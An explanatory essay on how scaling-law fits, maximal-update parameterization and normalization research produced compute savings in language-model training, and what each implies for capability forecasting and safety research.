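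All of these distortions shrink as models grow. Kaplan et al.'s measurements were accurate for the models they trained, but the slope at that scale did not extrapolate well to models a hundred times larger.

### The refit

Hoffmann's paper had a fitting error too. Its formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods and Chinchilla itself were close to 20. To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data for 240 runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again.

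The new fit gave a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other methods. A lead author on the Hoffmann paper confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding added to the error, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 shifts the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

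The early stopping also explains the strangely narrow interval that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for a, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu estimates that an interval that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis and found an interval more than forty times as wide, still centered on about 0.50.

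The refit did not change the main advice, and Chinchilla was already the right size. But other researchers had used the old constants in theories of scaling and in calculations of how to divide compute between training a model and running it.

### What the mistake cost

Pearce and Song write that the disagreement between the two laws led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently. We can roughly estimate the inefficiency by putting the published sizes of some large models into the refitted formula. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain from correcting the split between model size and data at each model's actual compute budget.

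| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.040 | 0.137 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.0 |

These are only estimates, since the constants come from DeepMind's models and data, and the formula fits worst when a model sees very little text for its size. Even so, the pattern is clear. In the first three models the data penalty is more than twice the size penalty, so most of the parameters the developers added were doing little. (For the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.7, though they note that it's often unclear which recipe developers were following.)

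So correcting a curve fit roughly halved the compute needed for a model like Gopher. That is a capability gain by any definition.

Developers have since trained models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it uses less compute each time it runs. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Beyond Scaling* (2025). That is about 39 tokens per parameter.

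### Understanding or engineering

This gain is hard to credit to theory, because Hoffmann and colleagues relied on the results of training 400 models. They did have a theoretical argument for the shape of their formula, which splits the loss into an unavoidable part, a part due to the model's size and a part due to limited training. Known results for simpler cases suggested that α and β should both be about 0.5, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. The theoretical values would still have produced the right recipe, because any two equal exponents imply that model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute.

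The order of events also suggests that the improvement didn't depend on theory. DeepMind corrected the recipe in 2022, and the explanations of Kaplan's error came in 2024, so in the meantime anyone could use the better recipe without knowing what was wrong with the old one.

The researchers were seeking this gain. Hestness and colleagues wanted to know which investments would most improve products, and Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best use of a fixed compute budget.

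On the other hand, scaling laws do seem to count as science. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which described planets and gases accurately before anyone could derive those laws from deeper principles. Kaplan and colleagues similarly compared their scaling laws to "thermodynamics" and hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics".

Scaling laws are probably best described as prediction without explanation. They are good evidence that careful measurement of training can speed up AI, but weak evidence that theory can. This isn't much comfort to someone worried about acceleration, because the valuable part of Hoffmann's result fits in a sentence (train on about 20 tokens per parameter), and a developer who reads it needs nothing else from the paper. Finding the result also takes little compute. Porian and colleagues recovered the right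 exponent with about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per experiment plus a similar amount for tuning, which together is less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute, although they already knew the answer.

### Better fits

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains how following the 20-token rule can make a scaling law hard to fit. If a developer trains every small model at exactly 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and both penalties become powers of N. If α and β are also nearly equal, as they seem to be, the two penalties have almost the same shape, and no fitting method can separate them. The paper proves that the uncertainty in A grows without limit as α and β approach each other. To learn how size and data trade off, the developer has to train some models at other ratios, even ones that look wasteful.

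The formula may also be slightly wrong. Hoffmann's version adds the two penalties, so more data helps a small model as much as a large one. Kaplan's raises their sum to a power, which makes the benefit of more data depend on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's structure with Hoffmann's exponents. On one set of training runs, its errors were less than half those of Hoffmann's formula when predicting results for larger models or longer training, though the two had almost equal errors on the furthest extrapolations.

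The exponent a may also vary between datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.50 on one collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek found 0.58 on another web dataset and attributed the higher value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset as DeepSeek and suspect that DeepSeek reused some of the data.

### Theories of the exponents

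Nobody can yet predict α and β for a realistic model and dataset. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations. The exponents may depend on how many independent ways the data can vary, on how networks pack many features into few neurons, or on how often each skill comes up in the training text. They may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a link between scaling laws and older facts about language. It starts from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common. From this it derives how fast a text's vocabulary grows with its length, then how fast the text's information content grows, and then a power law for the loss. Each step needs its own assumptions,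 and the paper leaves the exponents' values to a fuller theory.

Cagnetta and colleagues do predict a value, for the case where data is the only bottleneck. Their argument uses two measurable facts about text. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to guess, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) when the reader can see n earlier tokens. Tokens that are further apart are also less related, and the strength of the relation falls as n^(−κ) at distance n. (The letter κ replaces the paper's β, which already has another meaning here.)

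A model can only learn a relation that stands out from chance. In a dataset of D tokens, chance patterns have a strength of about D^(−1/2), so the model can use earlier tokens only up to a distance n* at which the real relation is equally weak:

n*^(−κ) = D^(−1/2), which gives n* = D^(1/(2κ))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining avoidable loss is n*^(−γ), or

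L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2κ))

For example, if κ were 1 and γ were 0.3, a hundred times more data would let the model use context from ten times further back, and its avoidable loss would halve.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both quantities on TinyStories, a set of short stories that language models wrote, and on a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they trained Transformers on each dataset, the measured exponents closely matched the predictions, with no constants adjusted to fit. The result is impressive but narrow, because both datasets are tiny by industry standards and the theory leaves out model size. It therefore can't yet replace the experiments used to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. The researchers also had to train models to measure γ, because counting every possible stretch of text is infeasible. They cite work that found power-law scaling even with artificial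 data that has no power-law structure, which suggests that the statistics of language can't fully explain scaling laws.

A working theory of the exponents could matter more for capabilities than the measured laws have. Dividing compute better between model size and data moves a developer to the best point on an existing curve, whereas a larger exponent makes the curve steeper, so the gain keeps growing with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged others to look for models and training methods with larger exponents. If Cagnetta's formula holds up, developers who already have a good Transformer would know to look for a larger exponent by changing the data, because changing the architecture wouldn't give them one.

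### Forecasting a model before it is trained

The same curves are useful for safety because they let a developer estimate how good a model will be before building it. In the best-known example, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of small models, which used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated it to GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without any partial results, and the final loss matched it closely. OpenAI wrote that predicting capabilities accurately is important for safety and hoped that registering such predictions before training would become common.

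It also tried to predict a more concrete measure, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

This method can't predict every ability. To extrapolate a success rate, OpenAI needed problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts. If small models lack an ability entirely, there is no trend to extrapolate, and those are the abilities a safety team would most want to know about in advance. Trends can also reverse. On one task about judging bets fairly in hindsight, models got worse with size until GPT-4 did much better.

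Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. Loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and a new skill may affect very few of them. Even a simple multiple-choice score is hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but also raise that of the most likely wrong answer from 15% to 35%. Its loss on the question would improve, but it would now get the question wrong.

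Scaling curves predict average loss well, which is all a developer needs to choose between a larger model and more data. They are less useful to safety researchers, because average loss doesn't show whether a model will be able to write malware or be willing to lie.

It would also be hard to release the forecasts while withholding the savings in training costs. OpenAI wanted predictable training mainly because tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error was too expensive, so the work that made the forecast possible also made training cheaper. OpenAI published the successful forecast but not the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety. *Beyond Scaling* criticizes this for leaving outsiders without a detailed account of how the forecasting works.

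A model's behavior can be hard to predict from its loss. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but that alone could not have told anyone that its truthfulness would change a lot and its toxicity hardly at all. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, while the 25,000 passages they generated from it were about as toxic as Gopher's.

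## Maximal-update parameterization and tuning large models on small ones

A developer who has used a scaling law to choose a model's size still has to choose its learning rate, and the best learning rate depends on the size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this with simple image classifiers. As the hidden layers widened from 256 to 8,192 units, the best learning rate fell by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network did very badly or failed to train with the rate that suited the narrowest one.

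Developers of language models had the same problem. For example, OpenAI had to lower the learning rate for larger versions of GPT-3. Most developers guessed a large model's settings from those of smaller ones, with mixed results.

Maximal-update parameterization (muP) keeps the best settings the same as a network widens, so a developer can find them on a small model.

### Why wider layers need smaller steps

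A unit in a hidden layer of width n takes n numbers from the layer below and adds them up with weights:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each x is about 1 in size and may be positive or negative. The developer wants h to stay about that size however wide the layer is, because numbers that grow with width eventually exceed what the hardware can represent.

Developers train most language models with Adam or a close variant. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so at every step each weight moves by about the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the gradient, whether the gradient is large or small.

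That direction isn't random. If a larger h would reduce the loss, Adam raises the weights whose x is positive and lowers those whose x is negative. All n changes then push h the same way. When the network next sees a similar input, h has moved by about

η|x₁| + η|x₂| + … + η|xₙ| ≈ ηn

To hold this constant as the layer widens, the developer has to make η proportional to 1/n.

The random starting weights, by contrast, are independent of the input, so about half of the terms are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. A sum of n random terms of size s is typically about s√n, so starting weights of size 1/√n keep h near 1. Standard software already uses this scale for hidden layers. In a wide network, h can therefore be near 1 before training and become very large after a single step.

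Suppose a layer grows from width 256 to 4,096, a factor of 16. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step moves h by about 0.26 in the narrow layer and about 4.1 in the wide one, which swamps its original value. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, brings the move in the wide layer back to about 0.26. The starting weights shrink only by a factor of 4, from 1/16 to 1/64.

Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere would slow learning in the parts of the network that don't sum across the width. The input layer of a language model, for example, is a lookup table that turns each token into a list of n numbers, each of which is a weight. A step of size η changes each number by η at any width. With a rate 16 times smaller, the table would learn 16 times more slowly, and in a very wide network, where the divisor would be larger, it would hardly learn at all.

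The output layer does add up n terms, to give each possible next token a score, so its learning rate also has to fall as 1/n. Its starting weights need to be smaller than a hidden layer's, because training pushes the layer's inputs in the direction of those weights, and the terms then stop canceling. The rules for Adam are:

| Layer | Size of starting weights | Learning rate | From width 256 to 4,096 |
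|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | no change |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | weights ÷ 4, rate ÷ 16 |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n | weights ÷ 16, rate ÷ 16 |

The table gives only proportions. The developer finds the constants in front of them by tuning the small model. (Transformers need one more change, in the attention mechanism, where a product of two lists of length d has to be divided by d instead of the usual √d. The reason is again that the lists become correlated during training.)

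### From infinite width to GPT-3

The rules came from work on infinitely wide networks, in which random sums settle to fixed values and training becomes predictable. In the best-known limit, the neural tangent kernel, the network's internal features barely change from their random starting values. This is a serious flaw in a model of deep learning, because the purpose of pretraining is to learn useful features.

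Yang and Hu (2020), both at Microsoft, looked for a better limit in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They considered a family of rules that scale the starting weights, the learning rate and certain fixed multipliers as powers of the width. They proved that if a rule in this family neither makes the network blow up nor leaves it unchanged, then in the limit either the network's features change during training or it behaves like a kernel, a simpler kind of model whose features are fixed. The standard rules lead to a kernel when the learning rate is low enough to avoid a blow-up. Maximal-update parameterization (muP) is the rule that lets every layer change as much as possible without a blow-up.

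To check that the limit was useful, Yang and Hu computed it exactly for two tasks, including learning to represent words as lists of numbers. The infinitely wide muP network beat both the kernel and ordinary finite networks, and the finite networks got closer to it as they widened. The infinite muP network also separated the names of American cities from the names of states, while the kernel arranged them almost randomly.

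Yang, Hu and collaborators at Microsoft and OpenAI then turned the theory into a way of tuning large models, which they described in *Tensor Programs V*. If a network of width 256 and one of width 4,096 both approximate the same infinite network, the best settings for one should be close to the best for the other. Yang and Hu had worked out the rules for plain gradient descent, so the team extended them to Adam and tried them on three language tasks:

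| Large model | Small model | Trials | Cost of the search | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | 64 | same as 5 trials at full size | 35.33 (median translation score) | 35.00 for those 5 trials |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | 256 | about one full training run | 1.683 (test loss) | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 467 | 7% of one full training run | 1.98 (validation loss) | 2.03 with original settings |

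When the team copied the small model's settings under the standard rules instead, training failed completely for both the translation model and BERT.

The GPT-3 search was cheap because the small model was 168 times smaller and the trials were short. The full run used 300 billion tokens. The team ran 350 trials on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion, and since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the ratio of costs is

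40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.07

On most tests, the tuned model did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. If the two trained on the same number of tokens, that is a compute-equivalent gain of nearly two. But some of the improvement probably had other causes. The tuned model used a newer encoding of token positions, which the team had also meant to use in the comparison model but left out by mistake. It also ran at higher numerical precision, because training with the settings from the search had crashed at the usual precision. The BERT result is smaller but more reliable.

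The method had limits from the start. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), don't transfer, because the right amount depends on how much data there is. The theory covered only width, so the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and length of training came from experiments. The best size for the starting weights did not transfer well across depth.

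### Depth, batch size and training time

Depth raises a similar problem to width. Each Transformer block adds its output to a running total that passes through the network. If the outputs of L blocks are unrelated, the total grows as √L, and if they all point in the same direction, it grows as L. So a developer could sensibly divide each output by either √L or L.

In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the chip company Cerebras, trained models with 2 to 128 layers. They found that the best learning rate stayed the same across depths when they divided by L, but not when they divided by √L or used plain muP. They named the successful rules CompleteP. The result contradicted earlier theoretical work, which had favored √L and argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth under either rule.

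CompleteP also reached the same loss as muP with less compute. In models with 1.9 billion parameters, it needed 11.8% less when each method used its best model shape, and 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers. Those are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.13 and 1.52. The smaller gain is the better guide, since few developers would give a model of that size 179 layers.

Seven months later, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple extended the rules again to cover batch size and training time, in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025). They named the result Complete(d)P. Under these rules, a developer who trains on 16 times as many tokens with the same batch size divides the learning rate by four. If the batch is also 16 times larger, the learning rate stays the same.

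The Apple researchers then used transfer to attempt a search that would be infeasible on a large model. Developers normally choose one learning rate and rescale it as needed across the network. The team instead tuned the learning rate and several other settings separately for each of 13 types of component. This is difficult because training collapses abruptly at some combinations of settings, and the boundary between these and the workable combinations has a complicated shape. Random search mostly failed, so the team explored outward from settings that already worked, using a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens of text.

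On that small model, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. The team then transferred both sets of settings, without further tuning, to a model that took about 600 times as much compute. The separate settings still gave a speed-up of 1.32 times. (The paper also gives figures of 420 times and 27% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens.)

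The 1.32 speed-up comes from using separate settings instead of shared ones. Both sets were transferred by the same rules, so the figure measures only what detailed tuning adds once transfer works. The speed-up fell from 2.3 to 1.32 as the model grew, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether imperfect transfer or something more basic caused the drop. The gain for today's largest models could be much smaller.

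Theory has narrowed the rule for depth to two options, dividing by L or by √L, but experiments have not yet shown which is better. The Apple team found that dividing by √L transferred just as well as dividing by L and gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They also point out that the code Dey's team released doesn't follow the team's own recommendation for one of Adam's minor settings.

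### Use in released models

Developers took up muP quickly. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists open models whose developers used some variant of it, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the largest companies is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*. This fits Imbue's report that developers use muP for production models, but nobody outside these companies knows how much compute it saved them.

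*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) also provides good evidence for muP, from researchers who had no stake in the method. They needed a way to set learning rates with little compute for a study of another question. They tuned small regression networks of width 48, transferred the settings to wider ones, and compared the results with a dense search at each width. muP consistently came close to the best result in the search, while copying the settings unchanged gave worse results as the networks widened. They then used muP for language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

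Results elsewhere have been more mixed, particularly for some language and image-generation models. New model designs also keep requiring new theory. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies the mathematics for grouped-query attention, a common way of saving memory, because the usual derivation fails when some weights are copies of others.

### Is muP doing the work?

The derivation above assumes that weight updates align with the input and that the weights themselves do not. Kosson and colleagues measured both alignments in language models and found that the difference disappears early in training. After a while the weights consist mostly of past updates, so they align with the input about as well as the next update does. Each update in their experiments was also averaged over a batch of about a million tokens, which makes it align less closely with any one of them.

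Once the difference is gone, each step should change the weights by the same fraction at every width, but muP makes that fraction smaller in wider networks. In a layer 16 times wider, muP reduces the learning rate 16-fold but the starting weights only fourfold. Each step therefore changes the weights by a quarter of the fraction it would in the narrow layer, which is right at the start of training but too small later.

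Kosson's team argues that weight decay makes up for this. At each step, weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction, ηλ, where λ is another hyperparameter. The shrinking eventually balances the growth that comes from training, and from then on each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If the developer raises λ 16-fold when muP cuts η 16-fold, ηλ stays the same, so each step still changes the weights by the same fraction. In the team's experiments, learning rates transferred well with this adjustment and poorly on longer runs without it.

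On this account, muP matters mainly because it makes a wide network's first training steps gentler, much as a longer warmup would. The team could often get good transfer from a suitable warmup schedule without muP's learning rates, although the schedule sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The dispute is more about why muP with adjusted weight decay works than about whether to use it, since the team still describes it as valid and practical, and CompleteP's rules already include the adjustment.

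Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, attribute nearly all of muP's advantage to a different part of the rules, the higher learning rate for the input layer. They compared muP with a version of the standard rules that already divides every learning rate by the width, and trained models with all 16 combinations of the four remaining differences. Restoring the higher input-layer rate alone made training stable and made the standard rules perform as well as muP.

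This supports the theory more than it might seem to, because *Tensor Programs V* had warned that lowering every learning rate together would leave a wide model's input layer almost untrained. Multiplying the input layer's output by ten had also given better results in the GPT-3 search. Under Adam, this has the same effect as making the layer's starting weights and learning rate ten times larger.

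Kalra and Barkeshli raise a stronger objection to the theory's assumptions. The theory lets the width go to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed, but real runs have far more steps than units in a layer. It also assumes a fixed dataset, although developers usually increase the data along with the model. They conclude that existing theory does not explain why muP works as well as it does.

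The mathematics also lags behind the practice. About four years after developers could first have used the method, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate under μP settles at a fixed value above zero as a network widens. Under the standard parameterization, it shrinks towards zero. The proof covers deep linear networks trained by plain gradient descent, so it doesn't establish the result for Transformers or Adam.

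### Fitting a formula instead

A developer can also skip the theory, find the best learning rate for several small models, fit a curve and extrapolate to larger ones, much as one does with loss. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, this is one of the two main approaches in practice.

Suppose the best learning rate is 0.004 at width 256 and 0.002 at width 512. The rate halves when the width doubles, so the fitted exponent is −1 and the predicted rate at width 4,096 is 0.00025. Someone could find muP's rule for hidden layers this way without having heard of muP. If noise in the measurements made the exponent −0.9, the prediction would be 0.00033, about a third too high. This error may do little harm, because the loss is fairly flat near the best learning rate, but the error grows as the fit is extrapolated to larger widths.

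A fitted formula can also cover cases where the original theory has no rule. The Apple team cites work by Bjorck and colleagues, who measured how the best learning rate falls as training gets longer and found exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model. Complete(d)P uses 0.5, which is partly empirical because the Apple researchers noticed the pattern in their own runs before finding a theoretical reason for it.

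Kalra and Barkeshli note that a fitted formula for the learning rate may fail outside the range of the measurements, and that the measurements require searches that use a lot of compute. A single fitted rate also has to suit layers that need different rates. In *Tensor Programs V*, a standard Transformer of width 8,192 did worse than a muP one, even at the standard model's best learning rate.

But a developer could fit a learning rate for each type of layer, or keep the standard starting weights and scale the learning rates layer by layer. Kosson's team cites a 2024 study in which the second option worked at least as well as full muP, and used that option in their own experiments. A developer who does this no longer needs most of the theory, though the theory's main contribution is still that different layers need different scaling.

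### Theory first

muP is probably the clearest case in deep learning of a theory that led to a practical method. With scaling laws, DeepMind corrected the recipe by measurement and others explained the error two years later. Here Yang and Hu had the scaling rules before anyone had used them to tune a large model. The gain was a spillover from their theory, though the researchers who turned the rules into a tuning method were plainly looking for savings.

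*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes muP as a notable achievement of deep learning theory, which seems fair. It also says that muP's rules guarantee improvement as width grows, but that is too strong for real language models, where the evidence comes from experiments.

Chan's objection, that people could have derived the same rules from experiments or a toy model, is also good. The argument for a hidden layer takes only a few lines and doesn't require infinite networks. Some developers had even found part of the answer by accident. Google trained its T5 models, which ranged from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with a single set of hyperparameters. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that this worked because their optimizer, Adafactor, scales each update to the size of the existing weights. In a hidden layer of width n, that makes the updates shrink as 1/√n,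 which is partway to the correct rule of 1/n.

Still, the T5 team had part of the answer but no rule that others could apply, and OpenAI was adjusting GPT-3's learning rates by model size at about the same time. The theory explained what each layer needed and why changing one setting alone would not be enough. That is a real contribution, even if the theory's assumptions hold for only a small part of training.

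### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

muP is useful for safety because it makes experiments on small models a better guide to large ones. When two models of different sizes behave differently under the standard rules, the cause may be their size or a badly chosen learning rate for one of them. muP makes the second cause much less likely.

This kind of confusion has misled researchers before. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers work best when about 100 times as wide as they are deep, and many developers adopted the ratio. Dey and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair to deep models because those models' settings were further from optimal. With CompleteP, models only about ten times as wide as they were deep still performed close to the best. A safety researcher testing whether a worrying behavior grows with model size could make the same mistake.

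Researchers can also transfer settings from a large model to a small one to study a failure with less compute. *Tensor Programs V* describes a Transformer of width 8,192 that kept breaking down midway through training. The team copied its settings to a model of width 256, rescaled them by the rules and reproduced the failure. They traced it to runaway values in the attention mechanism, and later confirmed the same cause in the large model. In another case, they reproduced the repeated breakdowns of a language model with 6 billion parameters in one with 100 million, and fixed the problem by retuning the small model.

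These are failures of training, though, not of behavior. The best settings transfer between sizes, but the trained models still differ. *Tensor Programs V* treats it as a puzzle that the best settings stop changing at small widths while the loss keeps improving as width grows. So a well-tuned small model can still lack an ability or a tendency that appears only in a larger one. Transfer is also less reliable when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset, and much safety training happens during fine-tuning.

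It would be very hard to publish muP in a way that helped only safety research. A researcher who wants small models to represent large ones needs the same rules for input, hidden and output layers as a developer who wants to tune a large model with little compute.

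## Normalization and optimizer analyses

With muP, the theory came before the savings in compute. Normalization layers and optimizers, which are also standard parts of training and have greatly reduced the compute it needs, have a different history. For each, published papers record what people believed about the method when they introduced it and what others found out later.

### Batch normalization

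*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) described a way to keep the signals inside a network at a standard size. For each unit, the network subtracts the mean of the unit's values across the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these by one learned number and adds another, which lets it undo the normalization if that would help. After training, it replaces the batch mean and standard deviation with fixed averages from the training data, so its answer for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

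Ioffe and Szegedy, both at Google, had a theory of why this should help. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers below, which are also learning, so its inputs keep changing and it has to keep readjusting. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that fixing the mean and variance would reduce it. The idea was plausible because researchers already knew that networks train faster when their input data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

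They tested the method on an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories:

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also with 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

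If each network uses about the same compute per step, the compute-equivalent gain was about 2.3 from batch normalization alone and nearly 15 with the changes it made possible. The original network could not use the higher learning rates. At five times its usual rate, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

Other researchers built on the explanation as well as the method. For example, the 2016 paper *Normalization Propagation* proposed a way to reduce internal covariate shift without batch statistics, partly because batch normalization doesn't work with a batch of one.

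In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the original paper's explanation. They trained an image classifier with random noise added after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs shifted constantly. If batch normalization worked by keeping those inputs stable, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

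The batch-normalized network with added noise trained nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one with no normalization, even though its layer inputs were less stable than those of either other network. Adding the same noise to the network without normalization stopped it from training at all.

Because the mean and variance might be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the layers below it were updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more internal covariate shift than those without. A 25-layer linear network had almost none without batch normalization. With it, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, but the network trained far better.

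Santurkar and colleagues think batch normalization helps because it makes the loss a smoother function of the weights. A gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed. When the loss is smoother, the gradient stays accurate over a greater distance, so the optimizer can take bigger steps. They found that gradients along the direction of a step changed up to nearly a hundred times as much without normalization as with it. They also tried other schemes, such as dividing by the average absolute value instead of the standard deviation. These worked about as well, though they made the layers' inputs shift more than with no normalization.

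*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a competing explanation. It agrees that covariate shift doesn't explain the gain, but attributes the gain to separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction, which lets the optimizer adjust each separately. Ioffe and Szegedy had noticed a related effect. If a layer's weights double, normalization cancels the doubling, so the output stays the same and the gradient halves. Weights that grow too large therefore automatically change more slowly.

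The explanation for batch normalization came before the gain, but it was probably wrong. Better explanations came when most networks already used batch normalization by default, and developers lost nothing by believing the old one. This makes it harder to judge how dangerous a theory is by how true it is.

### Where to normalize in a Transformer

Transformers use layer normalization, which takes the mean and standard deviation over the list of numbers that represents a single token, instead of over a batch. The designer has to decide where to put it. Each block of a Transformer computes some function F of its input x and adds the result to x. The original design normalized after the addition (Post-LN), and a later variant normalizes before the block (Pre-LN):

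Post-LN: new x = LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN: new x = x + F(LN(x))

Pre-LN also needs one more normalization at the very end, before the network makes its prediction.

Post-LN Transformers train badly without learning-rate warmup. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on a German-to-English translation task in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. A Post-LN model scored about 34 with 4,000 steps of warmup and 8.45 without any. With 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. The model needed warmup with plain gradient descent as well as with Adam, which is evidence against an earlier theory that warmup corrects a flaw in Adam.

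To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues calculated how large the gradients are at the start of training, when the weights are still random. The argument has three steps:

1. In a Post-LN model, every block ends with a normalization, so x has the same size at every depth. In a Pre-LN model nothing resets x, so after L blocks it is longer by a factor of about √L, like any running total of unrelated outputs.
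2. Layer normalization divides by the size of its input. If the input is twice as large, a small change to it has half as much effect on the output, and the gradient that passes back through the layer is half as large.
3. The last normalization in a Pre-LN model receives an x that has grown by √L, so it shrinks the gradients by √L. In a Post-LN model they don't shrink.

For a model with width d and L layers, the upper bound on the gradient of the last layer's weights is of order d√(ln d) for Post-LN and d√(ln d / L) for Pre-LN. At 24 layers, the Pre-LN bound is about 4.9 times smaller. When Xiong and colleagues measured models with 6 to 14 layers, the Post-LN gradient stayed at about 1.6 while the Pre-LN gradient fell with depth. Gradients were also much larger near the output than near the input in Post-LN models, but about equal in Pre-LN models.

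Xiong and colleagues concluded that a Pre-LN model shouldn't need warmup, and their experiments supported this. Without warmup, the Pre-LN model matched the Post-LN model's translation score, and it got as far in nine passes through the data as the Post-LN model did in fifteen. On BERT, a language model, the Pre-LN version needed about 500,000 steps instead of 700,000. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but its stated speed-up of 40% is only consistent with Pre-LN needing fewer steps.) The compute-equivalent gains are about 1.7 for translation and 1.4 for BERT.

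Not all of that was due to the theory. Several groups had already used Pre-LN because it made deep models easier to train, though they had kept the warmup. The analysis explained why it worked and showed that they could drop the warmup, leaving one less hyperparameter to tune. At about the same time, another group found by experiment that Pre-LN models train without warmup, so the field would soon have learned this without the theory.

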